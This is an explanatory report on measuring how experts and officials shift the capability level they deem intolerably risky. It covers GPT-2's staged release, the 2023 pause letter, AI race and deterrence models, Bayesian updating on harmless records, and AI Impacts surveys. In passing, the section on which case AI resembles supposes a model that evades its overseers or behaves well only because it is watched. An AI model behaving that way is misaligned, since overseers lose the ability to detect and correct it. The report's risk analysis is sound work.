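# Measuring shifts in where experts and officials place the AI danger line

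## What an AI danger line is and what can move it

An AI danger line is the level of capability at which a person or institution judges an AI system's risk to be intolerable. Capability means what a system can do, such as write working software, find flaws in a computer network or guide someone through a laboratory procedure. The severe harms people have in mind are mostly misuse, such as making weapons, and loss of control, in which a system acts and no one can correct it. Each person's line falls somewhere between a spelling checker, which few people would ban, and a machine that could overpower a government, which many would oppose. That line can move over the years.

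Two quantities fix that place. Perceived risk, written *r*(*c*, *s*), is the probability of severe harm that someone assigns to a system with capability *c* and safeguards *s*. Safeguards range from filters on a model's answers to a decision to keep the model locked inside the company. Tolerance, written *t*, is the highest probability of severe harm that the person will accept. If perceived risk climbs with capability, the danger line *L* is the lowest capability at which it reaches tolerance:

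*L* = min { *c* : *r*(*c*, *s*) ≥ *t* }

Someone whose perceived risk never reaches *t*, however capable the system, has no line. One person can also have two lines, one for training a system and a lower one for publishing it, because publication removes safeguards. Any change in *L* over time is a shift, and a shift is warranted if the evidence gained in the meantime justifies it.

### Four ways a line can rise

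Suppose an official rates AI systems on a test scored from 0 to 100. She estimates that, with today's safeguards, each point adds 0.05 percentage points to the probability of severe harm, so a system scoring 20 carries a 1% risk and one scoring 40 carries a 2% risk. The highest risk she will tolerate is 2%, so her danger line is a score of 40. Each of the following changes would by itself move the line to 80.

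| Change | Perceived risk at a score of 40 | Tolerance | Line | Systems she newly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 40 | – |
| Perceived risk falls: new evidence halves her estimate for the same systems and safeguards | 1% | 2% | 80 | Those scoring from 40 up to 80 |
| Safeguards improve: new protections halve the risk | 1% | 2% | 80 | Those scoring from 40 up to 80 |
| Tolerance rises: she will now accept 4% | 2% | 4% | 80 | Those scoring from 40 up to 80 |
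| The scale changes: a new test gives every system double its old score | 1% | 2% | 80 | None |

An observer who knows only that the line went from 40 to 80 cannot tell these cases apart. Views can also change without moving the line. If the official halves both her risk estimate and her tolerance in the same year, the two changes cancel out and the line stays at 40.

Tolerance can depend on what a rival might do, though it is easily mistaken for a fixed trait. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine a United States about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It believes that building the system carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it, with results it considers equally bad. If the United States cares most about its own survival, it builds and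 accepts the 10% risk. If it put the chance of a Chinese system at 5% instead, it would hold back, even with the same view of the technology.

Changes of scale can also be hard to spot, because people often define danger by comparison. A company might call a model dangerous once it gives a novice much more help than existing tools do. The year whose tools are used for the comparison is the baseline year. The standard stays fixed if the baseline year is always 2023, but it changes every year if the company compares the model with current tools. In that case, a model that would have counted as dangerous in 2023 may not be flagged later.

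### Piecing the line together

Almost nobody asks experts or officials where their line lies. One of the closer approaches is polling of the general public, cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The question at least included a capability and a condition. For experts and officials, researchers have to infer the line from four kinds of source, each of which supplies only part of the formula.

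Surveys of AI researchers provide probabilities and dates. The long-running series by AI Impacts, a research project, uses high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An estimate of the chance of disaster after HLMI gives one value of *r* at one very high value of *c*, under whatever safeguards the respondent imagines. It doesn't give *t*. To detect change, a survey team has to repeat its questions. In a repeated cross-section, the team asks a fresh sample each time, so the average can move because different people replied. In a panel, the team asks the same people each time and can see individuals change their minds, but it loses those who drop out.

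Forecasting panels and prediction platforms come closer to the form of *r*(*c*, *s*) because their organisers can ask for a conditional forecast, which is a probability that assumes something else happens, such as rapid AI progress. The condition can specify a capability that an ordinary survey question leaves vague, but the forecast still doesn't measure tolerance.

Companies publish something that looks more like a line in their frontier safety frameworks, which are policies linking capability thresholds to precautions. A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that triggers those precautions once a model has it. The threshold marks where the company promises to take more precautions, but the capability at which it would stop altogether may be far higher, or there may be no such point. Governments write rules, some of which use the amount of computing that went into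 a model as a stand-in for its capability. They also sometimes act against a particular system, which shows that officials judged something intolerable but seldom shows how likely they thought the harm was.

Combining these pieces requires measurement invariance, the condition that a question means the same thing to different groups or at different times. This condition is easy to violate. Roussel and colleagues needed a single figure for the risk a state takes by racing to superintelligence, and chose 15%. They drew on median forecasts of extinction around 5%, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to very bad outcomes, and an older survey's 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. Those are answers to three different questions. The 15% may be a sensible modelling assumption, but if a later team repeated the exercise and got 10%, that would be weak evidence that experts had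 become less worried.

### GPT-2 and the 2023 pause letter

OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, publicly drew an early danger line on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in text and can then write passages of its own. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would publish only a much smaller version because people might use the full one to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI did not estimate the probability of any of these misuses. It called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right.

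Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction to GPT-2 as largely negative, with complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking media attention. In the same week, then, GPT-2 was above OpenAI's danger line for publication but below that of many specialists.

OpenAI then changed its position in steps. In May 2019 it adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing successively larger versions with time between them to study the effects, and released a 345-million-parameter model. It judged that this model's misuse risk was higher than the smallest version's but substantially lower than the full model's, and noted that many others could already train something similar. In August it released a 774-million-parameter model and wrote that a partner's findings or actual misuse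 could still change the plan. It released the full model in November.

OpenAI's evidence for the final step was mixed. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version already public scored 6.72. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone, and publishing the detector would also help people evade it. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and other developers had released larger models since August.

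Within nine months, OpenAI went from withholding GPT-2 as too risky to publish to releasing it in full. The most likely cause is lower perceived risk, since no wave of misuse had appeared and the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. The baseline had also moved, because larger models were in circulation and GPT-2 added less to what a propagandist could already do. Whether OpenAI's tolerance for risk changed is unknown, because it never said how much risk it would accept. Part of the apparent shift was also planned, as OpenAI had said in August that it expected to publish the full model within months.

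The 2023 case concerned training, a stage before release. On 22 March that year the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Unusually, the letter covers every term in the formula. Capability is anything beyond GPT-4. The missing safeguards are shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, which the laboratories were to write during the pause. The letter expresses tolerance in words, saying that systems should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the plan had worked, better safeguards would have raised the line again.

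Even so, the measure changed within days from power to size. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the target as models "larger than GPT-4". The two measures differ because a well-trained small model can outperform a larger one.

No pause followed. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged this in its newsletter and wrote that the race between companies had intensified. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, observed that companies and consumers had sped up their adoption of AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, later identified 33 publicly disclosed models, released or in training by about mid-2025, that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. It estimated GPT-4 at roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵. More than a dozen of the others have higher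 estimates, and the largest, Grok-3, is at about 22 times GPT-4's figure. Many of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI based some of them on test scores, using a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when compared with known values. The estimates also understate the growth in ability, since developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing.

The signatories' own later beliefs are harder to establish. Elon Musk signed the letter, and his company xAI trained Grok-3. His tolerance may have risen once it was clear that competitors would not stop, or he may never have meant to hold to the letter's line if others did not. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI,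 and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, signed both. The first document asked for a six-month halt and the second for an open-ended prohibition. A person can consistently want both, so signing both does not necessarily mean that someone's danger line rose from GPT-4 to superintelligence in under three years.

### Rival states and shared fear

The placement of the danger line may matter most in proposals for rival states to restrain each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival project that threatens to produce a dominant AI. They do so for fear that the rival will lose control of its system, or that it will keep control and use it. Both sides could share the fear of lost control, and AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that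 it would alarm even a state's allies. But to share that fear, they must place the line in similar places. If one government regards fully automated AI research as intolerable and the other regards it as ordinary product development, the second will provoke a confrontation that it did not expect. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objects that the proposal has no clear trigger that a rival could monitor, and asks for more attention to Chinese differences in perception and risk tolerance. A mistake could lead to nuclear escalation, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts among the substantive drawbacks of this kind of deterrence.

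*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to show why one frightened government is not enough to prevent a race. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build artificial general intelligence, AI able to replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work, gains *A*, and the other gains *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss *K*, which stands for catastrophic risk. A cautious country has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating while the rival stays cautious therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected gain but also brings the loss *K*. If the added gain exceeds *K*, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *K* is larger, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual racing remains stable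 too.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same *K*, and list differing perceptions among the model's limits. The model can easily include unequal fears. For example, if *A* − *B* is 8 and *x* is 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 2. A country that puts *K* at 3 will hold back if its rival does. But a rival that puts *K* at 1 will accelerate regardless, and the first country then does better by racing too, despite its greater fear. Since *K* should grow with capability, each government has a capability level at which the cost overtakes the gain, and restraint fails while AI is between the two governments' levels.

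Roussel and colleagues reach a related result but are more hopeful. In their model, a state pauses when it thinks the harm from losing control would exceed a threshold. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the threshold is about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory if the rival also pauses, and nearly 9 times if it races. They argue that perceived risk is rising, which would lower danger lines. As evidence, they cite the 2023 letter, a poll in which 43% of respondents worried at least somewhat about extinction from AI, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. These all date from 2023 and each covers a different group once, so they show that concern was widespread but are much weaker evidence of how it has changed since.

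Experience could also raise the danger line. Each year that people use stronger systems without catastrophe gives them a reason to lower their estimate of the risk, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but this record justifies a higher line only if the harm would probably have shown up in it. Two governments may raise their lines at different speeds. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect rivals to disagree about how AI alters the balance of power, because AI capability can't be counted like planes or missiles and the available tests are imprecise. The same difficulty would let the rivals' danger lines diverge without either side noticing.

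## When a harmless record justifies raising the line

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 partly because months of public use had produced no strong evidence of misuse. People who work with AI often reason this way, and sometimes they are right to. They argue that because systems up to some level have done no severe harm, danger must begin at a higher level than people had thought, and so developers can safely go further. The first conclusion can be sound even when the second is false.

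A person's danger line is a judgement, and it can differ from the true line, which is the capability at which systems would actually begin to cause severe harm. Nobody knows where the true line is, and it may be a blurred zone, but treating it as a point keeps the arithmetic simple.

### A higher estimate and a more dangerous next step

Suppose an analyst thinks the true line is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 on a capability scale. Her best estimate is 5, the middle of the range. Developers then build systems up to level 4, and none causes harm. This record rules out a line below 4, which justifies raising her estimate to 7, the middle of the remaining range.

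But the next step is now more likely to cross the true line. Going from level 0 to level 1 had a 1 in 10 chance of crossing it, while going from 4 to 5 has a 1 in 6 chance, because one unit is a larger share of the remaining range. In general, once systems up to level *c* have proved harmless, the estimate of the line is (10 + *c*)/2 and the next unit has a 1/(10 − *c*) chance of crossing it.

| Highest level that has proved harmless | Expected true line | Distance from current systems | Chance that the next unit crosses it |
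|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 17% |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 50% |

The expected danger line rises by only half a unit for each unit of capability, so the systems catch up with it. A survey that recorded only the expected line would find experts placing danger at higher and higher levels of capability, while the chance of reaching the line at the next step rose from 10% to 50%. The survey also needs to record how capable the systems were on each date, on the same scale.

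The analyst's danger line also depends on her tolerance for risk. If she accepts up to a 20% chance that development has crossed the true line, her line starts at level 2. If others ignore it and build up to level 4 without harm, her line moves to 5.2. The rise is justified, but she now allows only 1.2 units of further development, down from 2. If she accepts at most a 15% chance of crossing the true line on any single step, she will approve the first four steps and refuse the fifth, even though the first four caused no harm.

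These numbers depend on the ceiling at 10. Without a ceiling, every unit of development could carry the same chance of crossing the line. If that chance were 18%, the true line would again start 5 units away on average. Harmless systems up to level 4 would then move the estimate from 5 to 9, but the distance would stay at 5 and the next unit would still carry an 18% risk. A harmless record is reassuring about the next step only if there is some reason why harmlessness at one level bears on the risk at the next.

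### Safe experience that carries over

A harmless record is a reason to raise the line if every generation of systems carries the same probability of severe harm and nobody knows what that probability is. Each harmless generation is then evidence that the probability is low. Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A harmful generation adds one to *a*, and a harmless one adds one to *b*.

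An analyst who puts the risk at 5% per generation might start with a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 1/20. After ten harmless generations she holds Beta(1, 29), and her estimate for the next generation falls to 1/30, or 3.3%. Her estimate of the chance of at least one harmful generation in the next ten also falls, from 34% to 26%. If her tolerance is 4% per generation, she can now accept a system she would have refused at the start.

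The size of the fall depends on how firmly she held the original figure. Beta(5, 95) also averages 5%, but it describes someone with much more prior information, and ten harmless generations lower the estimate only to 4.5%. Beta(0.1, 1.9) describes someone barely committed to 5%, and the same ten generations lower the estimate to 0.8%. Two experts who saw the same events could therefore give the same answer in one survey and very different answers in the next, without either making a mistake. To judge whether someone has overreacted to a harmless record, a researcher needs to know how confident that person was beforehand.

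### Which case AI resembles

AI comes closest to the beta case when a company releases models of similar ability, under similar safeguards, to similar users, and the feared harm would appear quickly and in public. GPT-2 fits reasonably well, because its last two versions were similar enough that people could learn about the larger one from experience with the smaller.

It comes closer to the first case when the harm requires an ability that no earlier system had. A model that cannot evade its overseers will not cause a loss-of-control disaster however long people use it, so its harmless record is little evidence about a model that can evade them. A model that guides a novice through all but one of the steps to a biological weapon may also have a harmless record, as may every model before it. Because frontier developers aim for new abilities, the first case is the safer default for the most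 severe harms. The beta model suits ordinary misuse of abilities that are already widespread.

Both examples assume that a dangerous system would have caused visible harm by now. Say an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and a year passes without harm. Her estimate should fall to 2.4% if a dangerous system had a 90% chance of causing visible harm within the year, but only to 18% if that chance was 10%. The second case may be more realistic for a system that behaves well because people are watching it, or for a weapons plot that takes three years to prepare.

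A person who raises her line because of a clean record is relying on two factual claims: that harm would probably have shown up by now, and that the next system resembles the past ones in whatever kept them harmless. If she has no grounds for either, the shift is complacent even if nothing ever goes wrong.

### Why steadily rising estimates are weak evidence of complacency

The pattern of estimates alone may not reveal complacency. Before the evidence arrives, a careful reasoner expects no change in her estimate on average. Just before developers build up to level 4, the analyst sees a 40% chance that the true line is below 4, in which case harm will occur and her estimate will drop to 2, the middle of the range from 0 to 4. She sees a 60% chance that no harm will occur and her estimate will rise to 7. The average of her possible future estimates, weighted by probability, is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6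 × 7 = 5, her current estimate.

This holds for any evidence, because if she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she would have grounds to raise it now. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale. An expert can predict, without contradicting herself, that she will *probably* be less worried next year, provided she also sees a smaller chance of becoming much more worried.

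The property applies only to a fixed quantity. "Will the next model cause a disaster?" is a new question each time a new model appears, so a rise from 10% to 17% doesn't violate the property. The property also applies across all possible outcomes taken together, but researchers see only one. The analyst's estimate goes up in every history without a disaster, so perfectly rational experts would raise their estimates year after year until the disaster, if there was one.

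Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) gives an example that works the same way. A politician will win an election only if he avoids a gaffe. In one version, three weeks remain, with even odds of a gaffe in each. An observer puts the politician's chance of winning at 1/8, then raises it to 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1 as each week passes without a gaffe. The estimate only rises, but the observer has made no error. A gaffe would have dropped it to zero.

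### Two tests for a series of beliefs

The martingale property can still expose errors if researchers have enough series of beliefs, including some where the bad outcome occurred. The economist Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed checking whether past revisions predict later ones. If *v*ₜ is the change in a forecast at time *t*, the researcher estimates

*v*ₜ = *a* + *λv*ₜ₋₁ + error

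Someone who uses all the available information has a *λ* of zero. A positive *λ* means that increases tend to follow increases, so the forecaster could have made some of the later change earlier. Nordhaus applied such tests to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of 51 showed positive correlation.

The test needs many sequences of at least three dated forecasts of the same event from the same source, because two successive revisions require three forecasts. *Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) points out that the test doesn't require knowing what eventually happened, which matters for questions about AI that may not resolve for decades. Where few forecasts of each event exist, *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) suggests pooling several events. Pooling is harder for AI because forecasts may not be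 independent. If one impressive model moves everyone's answers to every question in the same month, a hundred forecasters provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations.

Survey averages can also mislead. Dovern and colleagues studied monthly forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. Their summary, *How often do forecasters change their minds?* (2014), reports that *λ* was mostly around 0.5 to 0.6 for each country's average forecast but around 0.2 for individual forecasters. Averaging had made the forecasters look slower to revise their forecasts than they were. Similarly, if the average danger line among AI experts rose gradually over five years, different experts could have absorbed the same news at different times.

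Not all forecasters are slow to revise. In *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014) applied a version of the test that compares revisions with later errors to US Federal Reserve staff forecasts from 1975 to 2008. They found no significant sign that the staff had underused new information. The few detectable mistakes were overreactions.

A positive *λ* would be poor evidence of complacency. If an expert's line rises and then keeps rising, the test implies that her first revision was too small, so she was too slow to relax. A positive *λ* could also come from a line that keeps falling, which would mean she was slow to become alarmed.

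Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a person's belief moves with how much her uncertainty falls. For a belief with probability *p*, they define uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Someone who repeatedly changes her mind without becoming any surer is probably overreacting or forgetting what she knew. Someone who becomes very sure with hardly any movement may be underweighting new evidence.

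The politician's three clean weeks show why a single series can mislead. The observer's belief moves by (1/8)² + (1/4)² + (1/2)², or 21/64, while his uncertainty falls by only 7/64. Judged on that series alone, his belief moved three times as much as it should have. Once the histories with a gaffe are included, each weighted by its probability, average movement is also 7/64. If the election is many weeks away and the risk in each week is tiny, a clean history misleads in the opposite direction, because beliefs drift towards certainty in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no single series of small movements is enough to reject rationality. Unfortunately, we would expect complacency about AI to produce a slow upward drift of this kind.

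Augenblick and Rabin do get results from large datasets. In one, more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and their beliefs moved 20% more than their learning justified. The test requires repeated probability estimates for the same yes-or-no event, preferably from individuals and ideally until the event resolves. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when total movement across the dataset is at least 3. A forecast that starts at 5% has an uncertainty of 0.0475, so its expected movement by the time it resolves is also 0.0475, and a researcher would need about 63 such forecasts on separate events to reach 3. Questions about AI catastrophe will not provide these forecasts, but forecasting panels could come closer with smaller questions that do resolve, such as whether a cyberattack using AI will cause a given amount of damage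 by a given date.

Augenblick and Rabin show that if people report only an expected value on a scale with no natural limits, such as the line's position, any sequence of answers could be rational. The researcher also has to know how uncertain they were, measured as variance, the average squared distance from the estimate. The analyst's original range of 0 to 10 has a variance of 8.33. After the level-4 systems, her variance will be 3 if they are harmless (probability 0.6) and 1.33 if they are not (probability 0.4). That averages 2.33, so she expects her variance to fall by 6. Her expected squared movement is 0.6 × 2² + 0.4 × 3², which is also 6. Researchers could compare these two quantities for experts if surveys asked for a range along with a best guess.

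### Normalization of deviance and near misses

Since numbers alone are unlikely to settle the matter, past misreadings of clean records are also relevant. The best-known case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but engineers had found erosion as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that there was still a safety margin, and accepted it, then accepted more erosion on later flights.

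In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People in an organisation see a sign that something is wrong, nothing terrible happens, and they come to regard the sign as normal. In Vaughan's account, the managers and engineers were mostly following the rules and believed they were learning about the seals.

Both of the factual claims behind a clean record were false in their case. Erosion was evidence of danger, but they treated each flight that survived it as evidence of safety. The next launch was also unlike the earlier ones, because *Challenger* took off in air at 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any of them. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, seals had shown heat damage on three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four flights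 at 63°F (17°C) or below.

The case applies only partly to AI. Vaughan studied one organisation, and its story is famous because it ended in disaster. Plenty of other organisations must have relaxed a standard and been right to. The shuttle engineers also had a specification that allowed no erosion, so anyone could measure a departure from it. AI developers train their systems on data and then observe how they behave, so it is often unclear whether an odd behaviour is a deviation or just how the model works. Vaughan's account is therefore more useful for explaining how complacency feels to the people involved, who easily mistake it for experience, than for identifying it as it happens.

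Experiments come closer to isolating the mistake. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated managers whose missions were near misses about as highly as those whose missions succeeded.

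Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change decisions. Players ran a rover on Mars and chose whether to drive it through a likely sandstorm, with a 40% risk that its wheels would fail. Everyone received the same instructions, except that one group also got a paragraph about earlier near misses. In a 2011 article in *Harvard Business Review*, written with Peter Madsen, they reported that three quarters of the group told about the near misses drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups said they knew the risk was 40%.

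The near misses did not change the stated probability, but they made people more willing to accept it, which is a rise in tolerance as this report uses the term. Dillon and Tinsley describe it as a fall in felt risk, as distinct from calculated risk. Either way, a survey of danger lines that asked only for probabilities would have found no difference between the two groups, even though they behaved very differently.

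How people describe a near miss also affects how they judge later risks. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate subsequent dangers when they interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur. Dillon-Merrill (2020), writing about natural hazards, adds that people can evaluate the same facts differently depending on whether their own near misses suggested resilience or vulnerability. An AI company may therefore move readers' danger lines in opposite directions by reporting the same incident as "our safeguards held" or as "we were lucky."

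The rover result may not apply to AI, because the players knew the risk of wheel failure and so learned nothing new about it from earlier escapes. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI, so surviving several close calls might be evidence that the risk is low. Whether it is depends on how many close calls there were. Suppose an analyst thinks that 10% of AI generations will produce a close call and that half of all close calls end in severe harm, which again makes a risk of 5% per generation. She models the 10% as Beta(1, 9) and keeps the one-half fixed. If ten generations pass with no close calls, her estimate of severe harm falls to 2.5%. If two of the ten produce close calls and both end well, it rises to 7.5%. A disaster-free record can therefore justify lowering the danger line, but an analyst has to count the near misses to see this.

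### When alarming cases become rare

The psychology so far suggests that lines will rise too easily, but research on how people apply categories predicts that they will fall, at least under some conditions. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For half the students, the share of dots from the blue end of the range fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a steady mix showed no such change.

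The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, when the decline was sudden, and when they asked people to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who were most consistent. It also appeared in judgements closer to those about AI. In a study of 48 people judging faces, those for whom threatening faces became rare began to see neutral ones as threats. In another study, 84 participants acted as an ethics board reviewing 240 research proposals. For some participants, the share of unethical proposals dropped from a third to about 4%, and they started rejecting ambiguous proposals of a kind they had previously approved.

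If this happens with AI, evaluators whose models misbehave less each year will start to call milder behaviour dangerous. Their danger lines will fall, or rise more slowly than the evidence warrants, and they may conclude that safety isn't improving when it is. If alarming behaviour becomes more common, the prediction reverses. Levari and colleagues also ran the dot experiment in reverse, with 22 participants. Those who saw the share of dots from the blue end increase from 6% to 50% became less willing to call a dot blue. Similarly, an evaluator who sees troubling behaviour every week may start to reserve the word "dangerous" for the worst of it, which would look much like the normalization of deviance.

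How far the finding extends is uncertain. The participants were students making hundreds of quick judgements in one sitting, with almost nothing at stake, while experts judge a few AI systems over several years and can consult written criteria. The shift also affected borderline cases, and nobody began to mistake the purplest dots for blue. However, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most research on visual search, people miss *more* targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. Someone searching thousands of harmless AI transcripts for a single bad one may be closer to the people in those studies than to the students judging dots.

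A survey team could test for both effects by including the same descriptions of old systems in every round. If experts who considered a 2023 model acceptable in 2023 now call the same description dangerous, or the reverse, and no new information about that model has emerged, then their standard has moved.

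## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

A shift is easiest to detect when the questions stay the same. AI Impacts has kept them nearly the same in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of the 2023 questions as identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022. Each time, the team surveyed people who had recently published AI research, so the series is a repeated cross-section.

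### Who took part

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts recruited researchers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 survey went to a random half of those who had published there in 2021, because another survey team was using the remaining addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 738 people took part, or 17% of those contacted. The 2016 survey was smaller, with 259 answers to the question about HLMI. Its response rate was "somewhat higher" than in 2023, according to AI Impacts' October 2025 methods *FAQ*.

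For the 2023 wave, the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, 18,459 of which worked. That October, 2,778 people responded, or 15%. The survey took about 16 minutes. AI Impacts had first tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

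AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The following month, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. The published series therefore ends in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2023, each person estimated dates for only four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. It also randomises the wording. For questions about dates, half of the respondents give probabilities for fixed years, while the other half give years for fixed probabilities. Because the groups are assigned at random, a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

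### The questions about catastrophe

All respondents get one question about the long-run effects of HLMI. They are asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Since 2022, respondents have also received one of several questions about extinction. The any-cause version is "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The loss-of-control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version, new in 2023, is the any-cause version with "within the next 100 years" added.

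The table combines results from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues with more detailed figures from the paper's preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | Median 5% | Median 5%, mean 14%; 48% gave 10% or more (559 answers) | Median 5%, mean 9%; 38% gave 10% or more (2,704 answers) |
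| Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; 47% gave 10% or more (1,321 answers) |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control | Not asked | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | Median 10%, mean 19.4%; 51% gave 10% or more (661 answers) |
| Extinction or disempowerment, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4%; 41% gave 10% or more (655 answers) |

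The averages conceal enormous disagreement. On the any-cause question in 2023, Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

### Why the risk stayed flat while HLMI came closer

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, researchers' median forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. Yet the median risk estimate did not change on any question that AI Impacts asked in both surveys. This is puzzling, because earlier arrival leaves less time to develop safeguards, and researchers might be expected to worry more.

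One possible explanation is that two changes offset each other. If the harm can only come from HLMI, its probability by some year *T* is a product:

P(harm by *T*) = P(HLMI by *T*) × P(harm by *T*, given HLMI by *T*)

Suppose researchers in one wave put the chance of HLMI by 2100 at 75%, researchers in the next wave put it at 85%, and both groups put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. The first group must then believe that HLMI, if it comes, carries a 5/75, or 6.7%, risk of catastrophe, while the second group must believe the risk is 5/85, or 5.9%. The overall estimate of catastrophe is unchanged, but researchers now regard HLMI itself as about 12% less dangerous. Some of them may have moved their danger line above HLMI.

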